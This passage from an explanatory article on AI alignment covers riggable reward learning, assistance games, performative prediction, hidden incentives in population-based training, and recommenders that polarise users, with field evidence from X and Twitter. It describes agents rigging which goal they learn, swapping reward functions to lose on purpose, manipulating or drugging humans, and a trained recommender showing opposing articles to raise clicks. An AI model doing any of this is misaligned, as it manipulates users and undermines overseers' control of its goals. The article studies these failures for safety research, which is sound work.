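is the same for every policy $\pi$. If it depends on the policy, the process is riggable. Writers on AI alignment call the underlying idea conservation of expected evidence: someone who is about to look at evidence cannot already expect it to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because its expected average depends only on the environments' current probabilities and the goals that $\eta$ assigns to them.

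### Which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these conditions with a child who is deciding between two careers. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier career, so its reward function $R_B$ pays 10, while the doctor's reward function $R_D$ pays 1. There are four possible environments. In $\mu_{BD}$, for instance, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The kind of learning process depends on the child's prior beliefs about the parents:

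| The child's prior | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree: $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ have probability ½ each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent: all four environments have probability ¼ | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They disagree in a known way: $\mu_{BD}$ is certain | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

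When the parents agree, the right career is fixed before the child asks, and either parent will reveal it. The rule $\eta$ assigns $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$.

When the answers are independent, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the child cannot shift the expected goal by choosing whom to ask. But no rule $\eta$ is consistent with what the child learns. If the mother says "banker", the child is certain of $R_B$ although $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are both still possible, so $\eta$ would have to assign $R_B$ to $\mu_{BD}$ with certainty. If the father says "doctor", the same reasoning requires $\eta$ to assign $R_D$ to $\mu_{BD}$ with certainty. The rule cannot do both, because the parents disagree in $\mu_{BD}$ and the goal depends on which one the child asks.

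When the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

A little algebra gives the advantage of rigging for any prior. The mother says "banker" with probability $P(\mu_{BB})+P(\mu_{BD})$ and the father with probability $P(\mu_{BB})+P(\mu_{DB})$. Each extra unit of probability on banking is worth $10-1=9$, so asking the mother instead of the father gains

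$$9\,[P(\mu_{BD})-P(\mu_{DB})].$$

The process is unriggable only if these two probabilities are exactly equal. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* uses the example of a robot that finds a parent's diary to show how easily this equality can fail. Suppose the parents' answers are independent and the diary reveals that the mother will say "banker". Asking her is now worth 10, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so learning one true fact has made the process riggable.

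A riggable process can be hard to recognise from its description. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the 2020 paper, describes an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by questioning two guards, one of whom lies. If the AI immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, it may adopt the wrong goal, but it cannot influence which goal it adopts. If it first works out which guard is truthful and adopts that guard's answer only once it is sure, the process is riggable. An AI that expects the truthful guard to say "cake", but could deliver death more easily, can avoid becoming sure. Meanwhile, it might also force the guard to say "death".

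### Reversing an unriggable process

Even an unriggable process can let an agent reverse its goal. Suppose a coin toss will decide which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads it plays White, with a reward of 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays Black, with a reward of 1 minus White's reward. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

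Each reward function has probability ½ whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded when the side it plays fails to win. Because losing on purpose is much easier than winning, an agent that would normally win half its games can raise its expected reward from about 0.5 to nearly 1 by swapping. Unriggability fixes the average goal, but the agent can still change which goal it has in which situation.

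An agent can also pick a reward function at random instead of learning the right one. In an example from *uninfluenceable agents*, an agent can either wait for a human to confirm the right reward function or pick one at random immediately. If both options give each reward function the same probability, randomising is unriggable, and an agent that loses reward by waiting will prefer to randomise.

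Theorem 4 in the 2020 paper, a partial converse, shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a different set of environments. The counterpart gives each observation the same probability as the original does, and each complete history the same average reward function. A policy's value depends on the learning process only through that average, so the same policies are best under both.

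*why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates the theorem with a ghost that already has an opinion about the robot's career and possesses whichever parent the robot asks. The robot hears "banker" or "doctor" with the same probabilities as when its parents answer independently, but now either parent's answer has the same cause, which the robot cannot affect. This version also still works when the robot gets new information. For example, if it finds the ghost's diary, it revises its expectations equally for both parents.

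The theorem offers limited protection because it also applies to the chess agent. In an equivalent uninfluenceable version, a hidden fact settles in advance whether the agent should want White to win. The coin then puts the agent on the favoured side if it leaves the reward functions alone, and on the other side if it swaps them. In this version, swapping only lets the agent choose the easier side from which to reach that fixed goal. The observations, the rewards and the best policy are the same as in the original version. Swapping is objectionable because the designer wanted the agent to try to win, and neither condition includes that intention.

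### Accepting a certain loss

Even worse, a riggable process, unlike an unriggable one, can lead an agent to choose an action that scores lower by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child, who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", now loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career becomes the goal. By the banker's reward function, asking the mother yields 9 points and asking the father would yield 10. By the doctor's, asking the mother yields 0 and asking the father yields 1. Asking the father is better by both standards, yet the child asks the mother, because her answer makes banking the goal and the child then scores 9, while the father's answer makes medicine the goal and the child would score only 1. The child would still ask the mother at any penalty below 9 points.

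Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" when another policy is sure to do better under every candidate reward function. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable learning process never does this. They also prove (Theorem 7) that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. The relabelling replaces the candidates with other reward functions in a way that preserves weighted averages. An agent with a riggable process may therefore behave sensibly with its current reward functions, but learning the same way with others would lead to a guaranteed loss.

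### Learning what people would have said

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent pursue the goal it would have learned under different circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the function was written an hour ago, the agent cannot change it. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the function itself. The designers can remove this influence by referring to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

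To apply this in general, the designer chooses a default policy $\pi$, and the agent works out which goal that policy would have led it to learn in each environment:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho).$$

The agent's real actions do not appear on the right-hand side, so they cannot change the goal.

The paper tests this in a simulated grid of four squares by three. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Taking the money scores 10 under the banker's reward function, taking the stethoscope scores 1 under the doctor's, and every step subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines its goal. If it visits neither, it gives each reward function a weight of one half. The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial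 and error, and the experimenters ran each set-up 1,000 times.

A standard agent used the original learning process. A counterfactual agent used the construction above, with a default policy of walking to the mother, so its goal was whatever she would have said. The experimenters took her answer as the correct goal when they compared the two:

| Expected answers | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own learned goal | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
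|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only once it hears her say so. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent can still rig the process by refusing to ask. Its goal then stays half banker, so the money is worth 5 points to it before subtracting the cost of the step. When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and half the time his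 answer is wrong by the mother's standard.

The counterfactual agent does better in these comparisons partly by definition, since the father's answer would have been the standard if the default policy had led to him. The experiments show that the construction removes pointless questions and deliberate ignorance in a tiny world, but they cannot show which default will reveal what people really want.

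The agent also has to predict events that never happen. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it can learn to predict them if people form their instructions according to stable causal patterns that are the same under the default policy and the agent's own. For the customer assistant, the default might be a plain script, and the assistant would pursue what customers would have asked for after talking to the script. The company could estimate this by giving the script to some customers, provided they resemble the other customers and don't hear from them what the assistant said.

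Designers must also settle the details of the learning process before the agent runs. Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify the process during the run, it will almost certainly be riggable. A process based on asking a parent also needs exact definitions of "asking" and "parent", and nobody knows how to write these in general. An agent that cannot alter its goal may still have an incentive to learn it sooner. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

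A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* objected with the example of a learning process that always concludes that the right reward function is how much its human teacher smiles. The agent cannot influence that conclusion, so the process is unriggable and, by the formal definition, uninfluenceable. But the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling, as in Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard. The two conditions prevent the agent from influencing which goal is learned, but not from manipulating a human reaction that serves as the goal.

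### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the agent treats a person's reaction only as evidence of what the person wants and is not rewarded for the reaction itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard version. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the reward $R(s,a^{\mathbf H},a^{\mathbf R};\theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the human's action $a^{\mathbf H}$, the robot's action $a^{\mathbf R}$ and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. The parameter is drawn at random at the start and only the human sees it, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

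Because the human and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach and it has a reason to learn. In one example, $\theta$ is the value of a paperclip and $1-\theta$ the value of a staple. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$. If the human considered only her own items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

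The robot would gain nothing by tricking her into making paperclips, because that would not change $\theta$ and would spoil the robot's evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues classify this design as uninfluenceable and show that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only incentive regarding the user's data is to make them more informative. One of these is that rewards do not depend on the data themselves, an assumption that fails when the goal is to get smiles.

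The robot may still influence what people do. In an example from *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), a human walks through a maze towards a target unknown to the learning agent, which can unlock doors. The doors it opens affect the human's route, and a good choice lets the agent learn the target sooner, but the target stays where it is.

Researchers have disputed how much protection this gives. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that a robot able to predict and manipulate people could force them to confirm whichever goal was easiest to satisfy. In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that would do this. He reasoned that an agent that knows it caused a statement will not treat it as evidence of what the person wanted, while an agent that doesn't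 know this has no reason to cause the statement.

Another commenter, jessicata, supported this with a numerical example. Suppose a person has a 40% chance of liking heroin. Receiving it is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who does not, and the robot believes that people correctly report whether they like it 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving heroin has an expected value of $0.4\times5-0.6\times5=-1$, so the robot does not give it.

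The protection depends on the robot using one consistent model of people. Suppose it correctly predicts that anyone who receives heroin will say they like it, but still treats that statement as 80% reliable. After hearing it, the robot would put the chance that the person likes heroin at $0.32/(0.32+0.12)$, or about 73%, and the value of having given it at about $+2.3$. The robot can predict this result in advance, so it gives the heroin. A developer could accidentally create this inconsistency by improving the robot's predictions of behaviour without updating an old assumption about honesty. Everitt and colleagues explain that the robot cannot correct that assumption from experience because it never observes $\theta$, so the designer has to specify how people's behaviour depends on $\theta$. The usual specification, that people act roughly rationally, does not describe people whom the robot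 has manipulated.

### Whether the goal exists at the start

The case for a fixed $\theta$ is strongest for everyday requests. A customer who asks whether a warranty covers a cracked screen had that goal before the assistant replied. Treating such goals as fixed also removes the agent's incentive to change them and keeps the mathematics manageable. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games from about ten possible goals in most earlier work to about $10^{400}$, but still draws $\theta$ once, at the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version, in which the human's preferences are again private information.

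A commenter on *uninfluenceable agents* objects that people construct their ultimate values by reflecting over time, so a model that treats those values as the cause of everything a person does will learn the wrong ones. Another commenter replies that the values are already implicit in how a person's brain works, since otherwise the person would have no reason to care how the reflection turns out. The first commenter partly agrees, but separates narrow values, such as having a pleasant time now, from ambitious ones about the long-run future. In this commenter's view, narrow values may well exist at the start, and caring about one's own reflection may be one of them, but ambitious values are a product of that reflection.

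A defender of the fixed $\theta$ could define it to include how a person would respond to being changed. The pupil who dislikes scales in January and values them in December would then have had one constant preference, for scales after a year of good teaching. But this definition also allows Armstrong's argument from the 2016 exchange, that a person who asks for more heroin after someone has forced it on them has always liked heroin under those conditions. A robot that believed this could give them the drug without changing $\theta$.

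## Feedback loops in prediction and recommendation

If people react to a program's predictions, its score depends on its influence over them, even if the program doesn't plan ahead. For example, when a video site predicts that a visitor will watch a clip for a long time, it puts the clip at the top of the page, and the visitor watches longer because it is there. The site then checks its prediction against a watch time that the prediction helped increase.

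### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. It gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when drivers crowd onto a road because a traffic service predicted it would be clear.

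Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed probability distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, $\mathcal D(w)$, which gives the distribution of the data $z$ that results from deploying a model with parameters $w$. A loss $\ell(z;w)$ measures how badly the model predicts $z$. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it brings about:

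$$w_{\mathrm{PS}}=\arg\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(w_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;w).$$

It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would bring about:

$$w_{\mathrm{PO}}=\arg\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(w)}\,\ell(z;w).$$

Developers usually cope with changing data by retraining. After deploying a model, they collect new data, fit a new model to the data and deploy it. Suppose that when the video site predicts visitors will watch a clip for $p$ minutes, they watch for $10+0.5p$ minutes on average. If the first model predicts 0, visitors watch for 10 minutes, so the next model predicts 10. Visitors then watch for 15 minutes, then 17.5, and with each retraining the predictions get closer to 20, the only value at which $10+0.5p=p$.

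When the model predicts 20 minutes, it is right on average, and further retraining leaves it unchanged. But the prediction itself causes half of that viewing time, since visitors would watch for 10 minutes if the model predicted 0. The site cannot discover this by testing the model on fresh data. In their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data these models produce never provide evidence against them.

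Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model under conditions on the loss and on the model's influence. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in $w$ at a rate of at least $\gamma$. Its gradient must change by at most $\beta$ times any change in the data or in $w$. Finally, changing $w$ by some distance must move the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance, where the movement is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges if

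$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2. If the site's prediction shifts every visitor's viewing time equally, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the distance halves each round, from 20 to 10 to 5.

Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

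### Gaining accuracy by making people predictable

Each round of retraining treats the latest data as given, so it does not search for useful ways to influence people. A learner that sees how its predictions change the data can do so. Suppose that a higher prediction also makes visitors behave more alike, perhaps because a prominent clip starts playing automatically and fewer people follow their own habits. Let the variance of viewing times be $100-2p$ for predictions up to 50. The expected squared error is then the square of the average mistake plus the variance:

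$$(10-0.5p)^2+100-2p.$$

| Prediction $p$ | Average viewing time | Squared average mistake | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 24 | 22 | 4 | 52 | 56 |
| 30 | 25 | 25 | 40 | 65 |

Retraining still ends at 20, because the variance in the data already collected is the same whatever the next model predicts. A learner that accounts for its own effect chooses 24. This overestimates the average by 2 minutes, which adds 4 to the expected error, but the higher prediction reduces the variance by 8.

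Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing error learning, which is fitting current data better, and steering, which is moving people to a distribution that is easier to predict. If the site changed its prediction from 20 to 24 and visitors did not react, its expected error would rise from 60 to 76. Their reaction reduces the error by 20, to 56, so the improvement over the original 60 comes entirely from steering.

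The falling variance in this example is an assumption, but yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks become less variable as their probability moves away from one half. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. With both parameters set to 0.2, the stable model correctly predicts a 75% chance of heads for one kind of coin. The optimal model predicts about 83% for that coin, but it lands heads only about 77% of the time. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided, which reduces the expected squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

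A firm that has little influence over people has little to gain from steering them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data with any action in a given set. Under certain regularity conditions, the extra accuracy a firm can gain by steering people is at most a constant times this power. A forecasting service with a few hundred users therefore has less reason to steer traffic than one with millions.

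### Retraining when influence is strong

The convergence condition covers only models with limited influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies what happens when influence exceeds that limit, using watch time as an example. In its model, the average outcome equals a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, plus the prediction multiplied by a feedback coefficient. In the example above, the signal contributes 10 minutes and the coefficient is 0.5. If the coefficient were 1.5, successive rounds of retraining would give 10, 25 and 47.5 minutes, and the results would grow without limit.

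Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth. If the loss includes $\delta$ times the square of the prediction, each round replaces $p$ with $(10+1.5p)/(1+\delta)$. With $\delta=1$, the predictions approach 20 minutes. Visitors then watch for 40 minutes, so the predictions are far too low, but they stay proportional to the stable signal across videos, so the site would still rank better videos higher.

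That depends on every video having the same feedback coefficient. If the coefficient varies, as Hardt also allows, the predictions need not be proportional to quality. For example, one clip might have a signal of 10 and a coefficient of 0.5, and another a signal of 8 and a coefficient of 0.7. Without a penalty, the predictions settle under retraining at 20 minutes for the better clip and $8/(1-0.7)\approx26.7$ minutes for the worse one. The site puts the worse clip first because promotion has more effect on its viewers, even though no step in the retraining was designed to find such an effect.

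The site could detect this by comparing successive rounds. Hardt proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to recover the coefficient. In the first example, the prediction rises by 10 and then by 5, so the coefficient is $5/10=0.5$, and the signal is $15-0.5\times10=10$. The calculation assumes that the coefficient and the signal stay the same between rounds, so it could give the wrong answer for a site whose recommendations are gradually changing people's tastes.

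### Hidden incentives

A developer who believes that a learner cannot see its own influence may accidentally give it a way to do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how this can happen in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender can cause it by driving some users away, as the gym did with members who complained, or by changing what its remaining users like. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its data by preventing crashes.

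Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. They call the incentive revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance would explain, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a recommender could predict clicks more accurately if its least predictable users left. The incentive to drive them away stays hidden if training never connects a recommendation with who visits the site later.

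Population-based training can reveal such an incentive. It trains many learners in parallel and, every $T$ steps, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Even if each learner optimises only for the present step, this selection favours learners that improved their later scores by changing their data.

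Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should find any incentive its training reveals. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for both is 0. But if its guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step, instead of having a variance of $\sigma^2$. A guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it by $\sigma^2$ at the next step. The learner fails the test if it makes such guesses, since its task was only to predict the numbers, not to influence them.

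The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains an agent half a point now but loses it one point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −½. The experimenters trained the agents to consider only their immediate reward, so an agent passes the test by defecting. An agent that cooperates has learned to give up reward now for better conditions later.

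Models trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Under population-based training, large populations often failed, and shorter intervals led to more failures. The experimenters changed only the training method and kept the loss and rewards the same.

One explanation is that selection takes account of reward over a longer period than the individual learners do, but this does not explain why population-based training failed even when $T$ was 1. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is benefiting from it. They ran two further experiments to separate the explanations. In one, an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over the last $T$ steps produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than 1. In the other, Q-learning agents with no outer algorithm and no weight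 on future reward mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. This required an artificial starting memory and a fixed starting state, without which the agents always defected. Still, it shows that giving future reward no weight does not guarantee that an agent will act as if it ignored the future.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive, a competitor, gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

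It worked poorly in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, predicted which article the current user would click and put one type of article at the top. Showing a type of article increased the user's interest in it. Users of the same type as the current user also became more likely to return if the top article interested them and less likely if it did not.

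Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed the interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the service. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at accuracies below 60% and more change above 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit their influence. The pattern also depended on the mix of users changing faster than their interests.

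Context swapping did not noticeably slow or reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the news service become different over time. In the unit tests, the same behaviour is best in every copy, but in the news service, a recommender may learn from users who like sport and then move to a copy where most users have come to prefer politics. Without population-based training, swapping mainly impaired learning. A company that rotated recommenders among groups of real users might have the same problem, since each group would have adapted to different recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues later tried path-specific training in the same simulation.

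### Recommenders that polarise their users

A recommender that plans ahead can influence people more deliberately. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems trained to maximise engagement over a series of recommendations. They define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system could gain reward by affecting the user's preferences. The system exploits it if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, under the same training, if recommendations could not change preferences.

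In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies which found that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

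Rough arithmetic shows how this could increase total clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing article multiplies the left-wing user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by 1.1. Showing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the user is less likely to click it, but adds 0.04 to the expected clicks from each later left-wing article. The gain therefore exceeds the loss after eight left-wing articles. A system that recommends only left-wing articles would get an expected $30\times0.4=12$ clicks. One that starts with seven right-wing articles would reach the 75% limit and get an expected $7\times0.1+23\times0.75=17.95$.

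The trained system followed this kind of strategy. It first showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles to find out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, although few users clicked them, and switched to left-wing ones for roughly the second half of the series. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already preferred, because the simulation offered no way to polarise them. The strategy also generalised to types of user absent from its training.

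Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained policy with a simple one that chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with whichever had earned the most clicks. The simple policy earned similar rewards. They conclude that safer policies were available and that training still repeatedly led to tampering. But the simple policy also polarises partisan users by accident, because about a third of its random recommendations would come from the opposing side. A policy that could not benefit from polarisation would be a better comparison.

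They also argue that some remedies for reward tampering do not apply here. Those remedies stop an agent from corrupting the rule that scores it, but in this simulation a click is always worth one point, and the user's click rate changes instead. Some also require that people's hidden preferences not affect what the agent observes next, whereas a recommender learns from clicks because preferences affect them. Carroll and colleagues have proposed penalising recommenders for the preference shifts they induce.

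### Whether real feeds change people

These simulations assume that recommendations affect people, so they cannot show how large the effect is in reality. Public criticism of recommender systems often treats three claims as one, though the evidence differs for each: that feeds change people, that those changes raise the metric, and that training selected the system because it caused them.

The clearest evidence that feeds can change people comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US election campaign. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had volunteers install a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence.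 The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for seven days moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. These shifts are small on a 100-degree scale, and the intervals come close to zero, though Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts with three years or more of the usual trend in American polarisation. The first group moved by only about 2 degrees even though it lost about 91% of its hostile posts. Anger and sadness changed by roughly 4 to 5 points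 out of 100 while people were using the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions.

An audit of Twitter found immediate reactions in the same direction. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

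The engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. The political tweets it selected left readers feeling worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. The audit recorded these reactions immediately, for individual tweets, and did not test whether they lasted.

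Other experiments found little or no effect on polarisation. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that measured users' attitudes two weeks to three months after it began and found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on polarisation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on naturalistic experiments on YouTube.

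These results are compatible with the experiment on X, whose designers selected hostile posts directly. Replacing a whole ranking algorithm, by contrast, changes many kinds of content at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Neither kind of experiment can detect an influence that takes years, or one that works through the people who write the posts. If writers learn that angry posts spread further, feeds without engagement ranking will become angrier too, so comparing users with and without it will miss part of the effect.

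### Whether the changes raise the metric

Milli and colleagues report that, in Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform when tweets were ranked by engagement than when they appeared in date order. But when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like them, users rated the tweets selected by engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological list, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking seems to raise engagement less by changing people's tastes than by showing them things that catch their attention, including some they say on reflection they do not want.

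Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking by users' stated preferences, using the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated. This ranking showed less anger and less partisan content than the engagement ranking. But the difference came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced this problem. Stated preferences are still a measured reaction, and a system trained on them over time could also influence what users say they prefer.

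Changed attitudes would raise the metric only if people whose feelings had shifted engaged more as a result. Piccardi and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in their experiment on X, which had no significant effect on time spent, the number of sessions, reshares or likes. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

However, a study of this size could miss a small effect. Participants who saw more hostile posts reshared at a rate of 1.07%, against 0.52% in their control group, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues expect any real effect to be small, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users could still detect it and choose a ranking because of it.

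### Whether training selected for influence

In the experiment on X, the researchers decided which posts to move, so the result cannot show that the platform's own algorithm had learned to polarise anyone. The Twitter audit examined the platform's own ranking, but that ranking might favour hostile tweets only because people react to them immediately. It would then change readers' feelings as a side effect, and would rank the same tweets first even if nobody's feelings changed. Users' own choices also affect what they see. Milli and colleagues cite studies of YouTube which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, whereas earlier researchers had blamed recommendations.

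Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a suitable test is to retrain the system in a world where recommendations cannot change preferences and see whether it recommends the same things. Researchers can run this test in a simulation but not with real users, and none of these field studies includes a substitute.

The known methods platforms use to build their rankings could plausibly select for influence on users, but this has not been established. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes. A model trained only to predict immediate reactions is not directly trained to change a reader's later tastes. But platforms also run experiments that compare versions of a ranking algorithm, and they keep the versions that bring users back. If each user stays with one version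 for weeks, this selection can favour a version that changed its users in ways that make them return more, much as population-based training did in the simulated news service. A platform could test for this by moving some users to a different version halfway through. If people who had used one version later engaged more under every other version too, that version would have changed the people and not just shown them more engaging posts.

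## Language models trained on people's approval

A language model writes its own replies, whereas a news feed can only rank posts that other people have written. Training on people's reactions can therefore affect everything about a reply, including its tone, its claims and what it leaves out. Most of the evidence about language models concerns replies that exploit people's existing reactions rather than replies that change the people.

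### How ratings become a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Paid raters typically read two replies, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$ and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model $r$ to these choices, commonly by assuming that a rater prefers $y_1$ with probability

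$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

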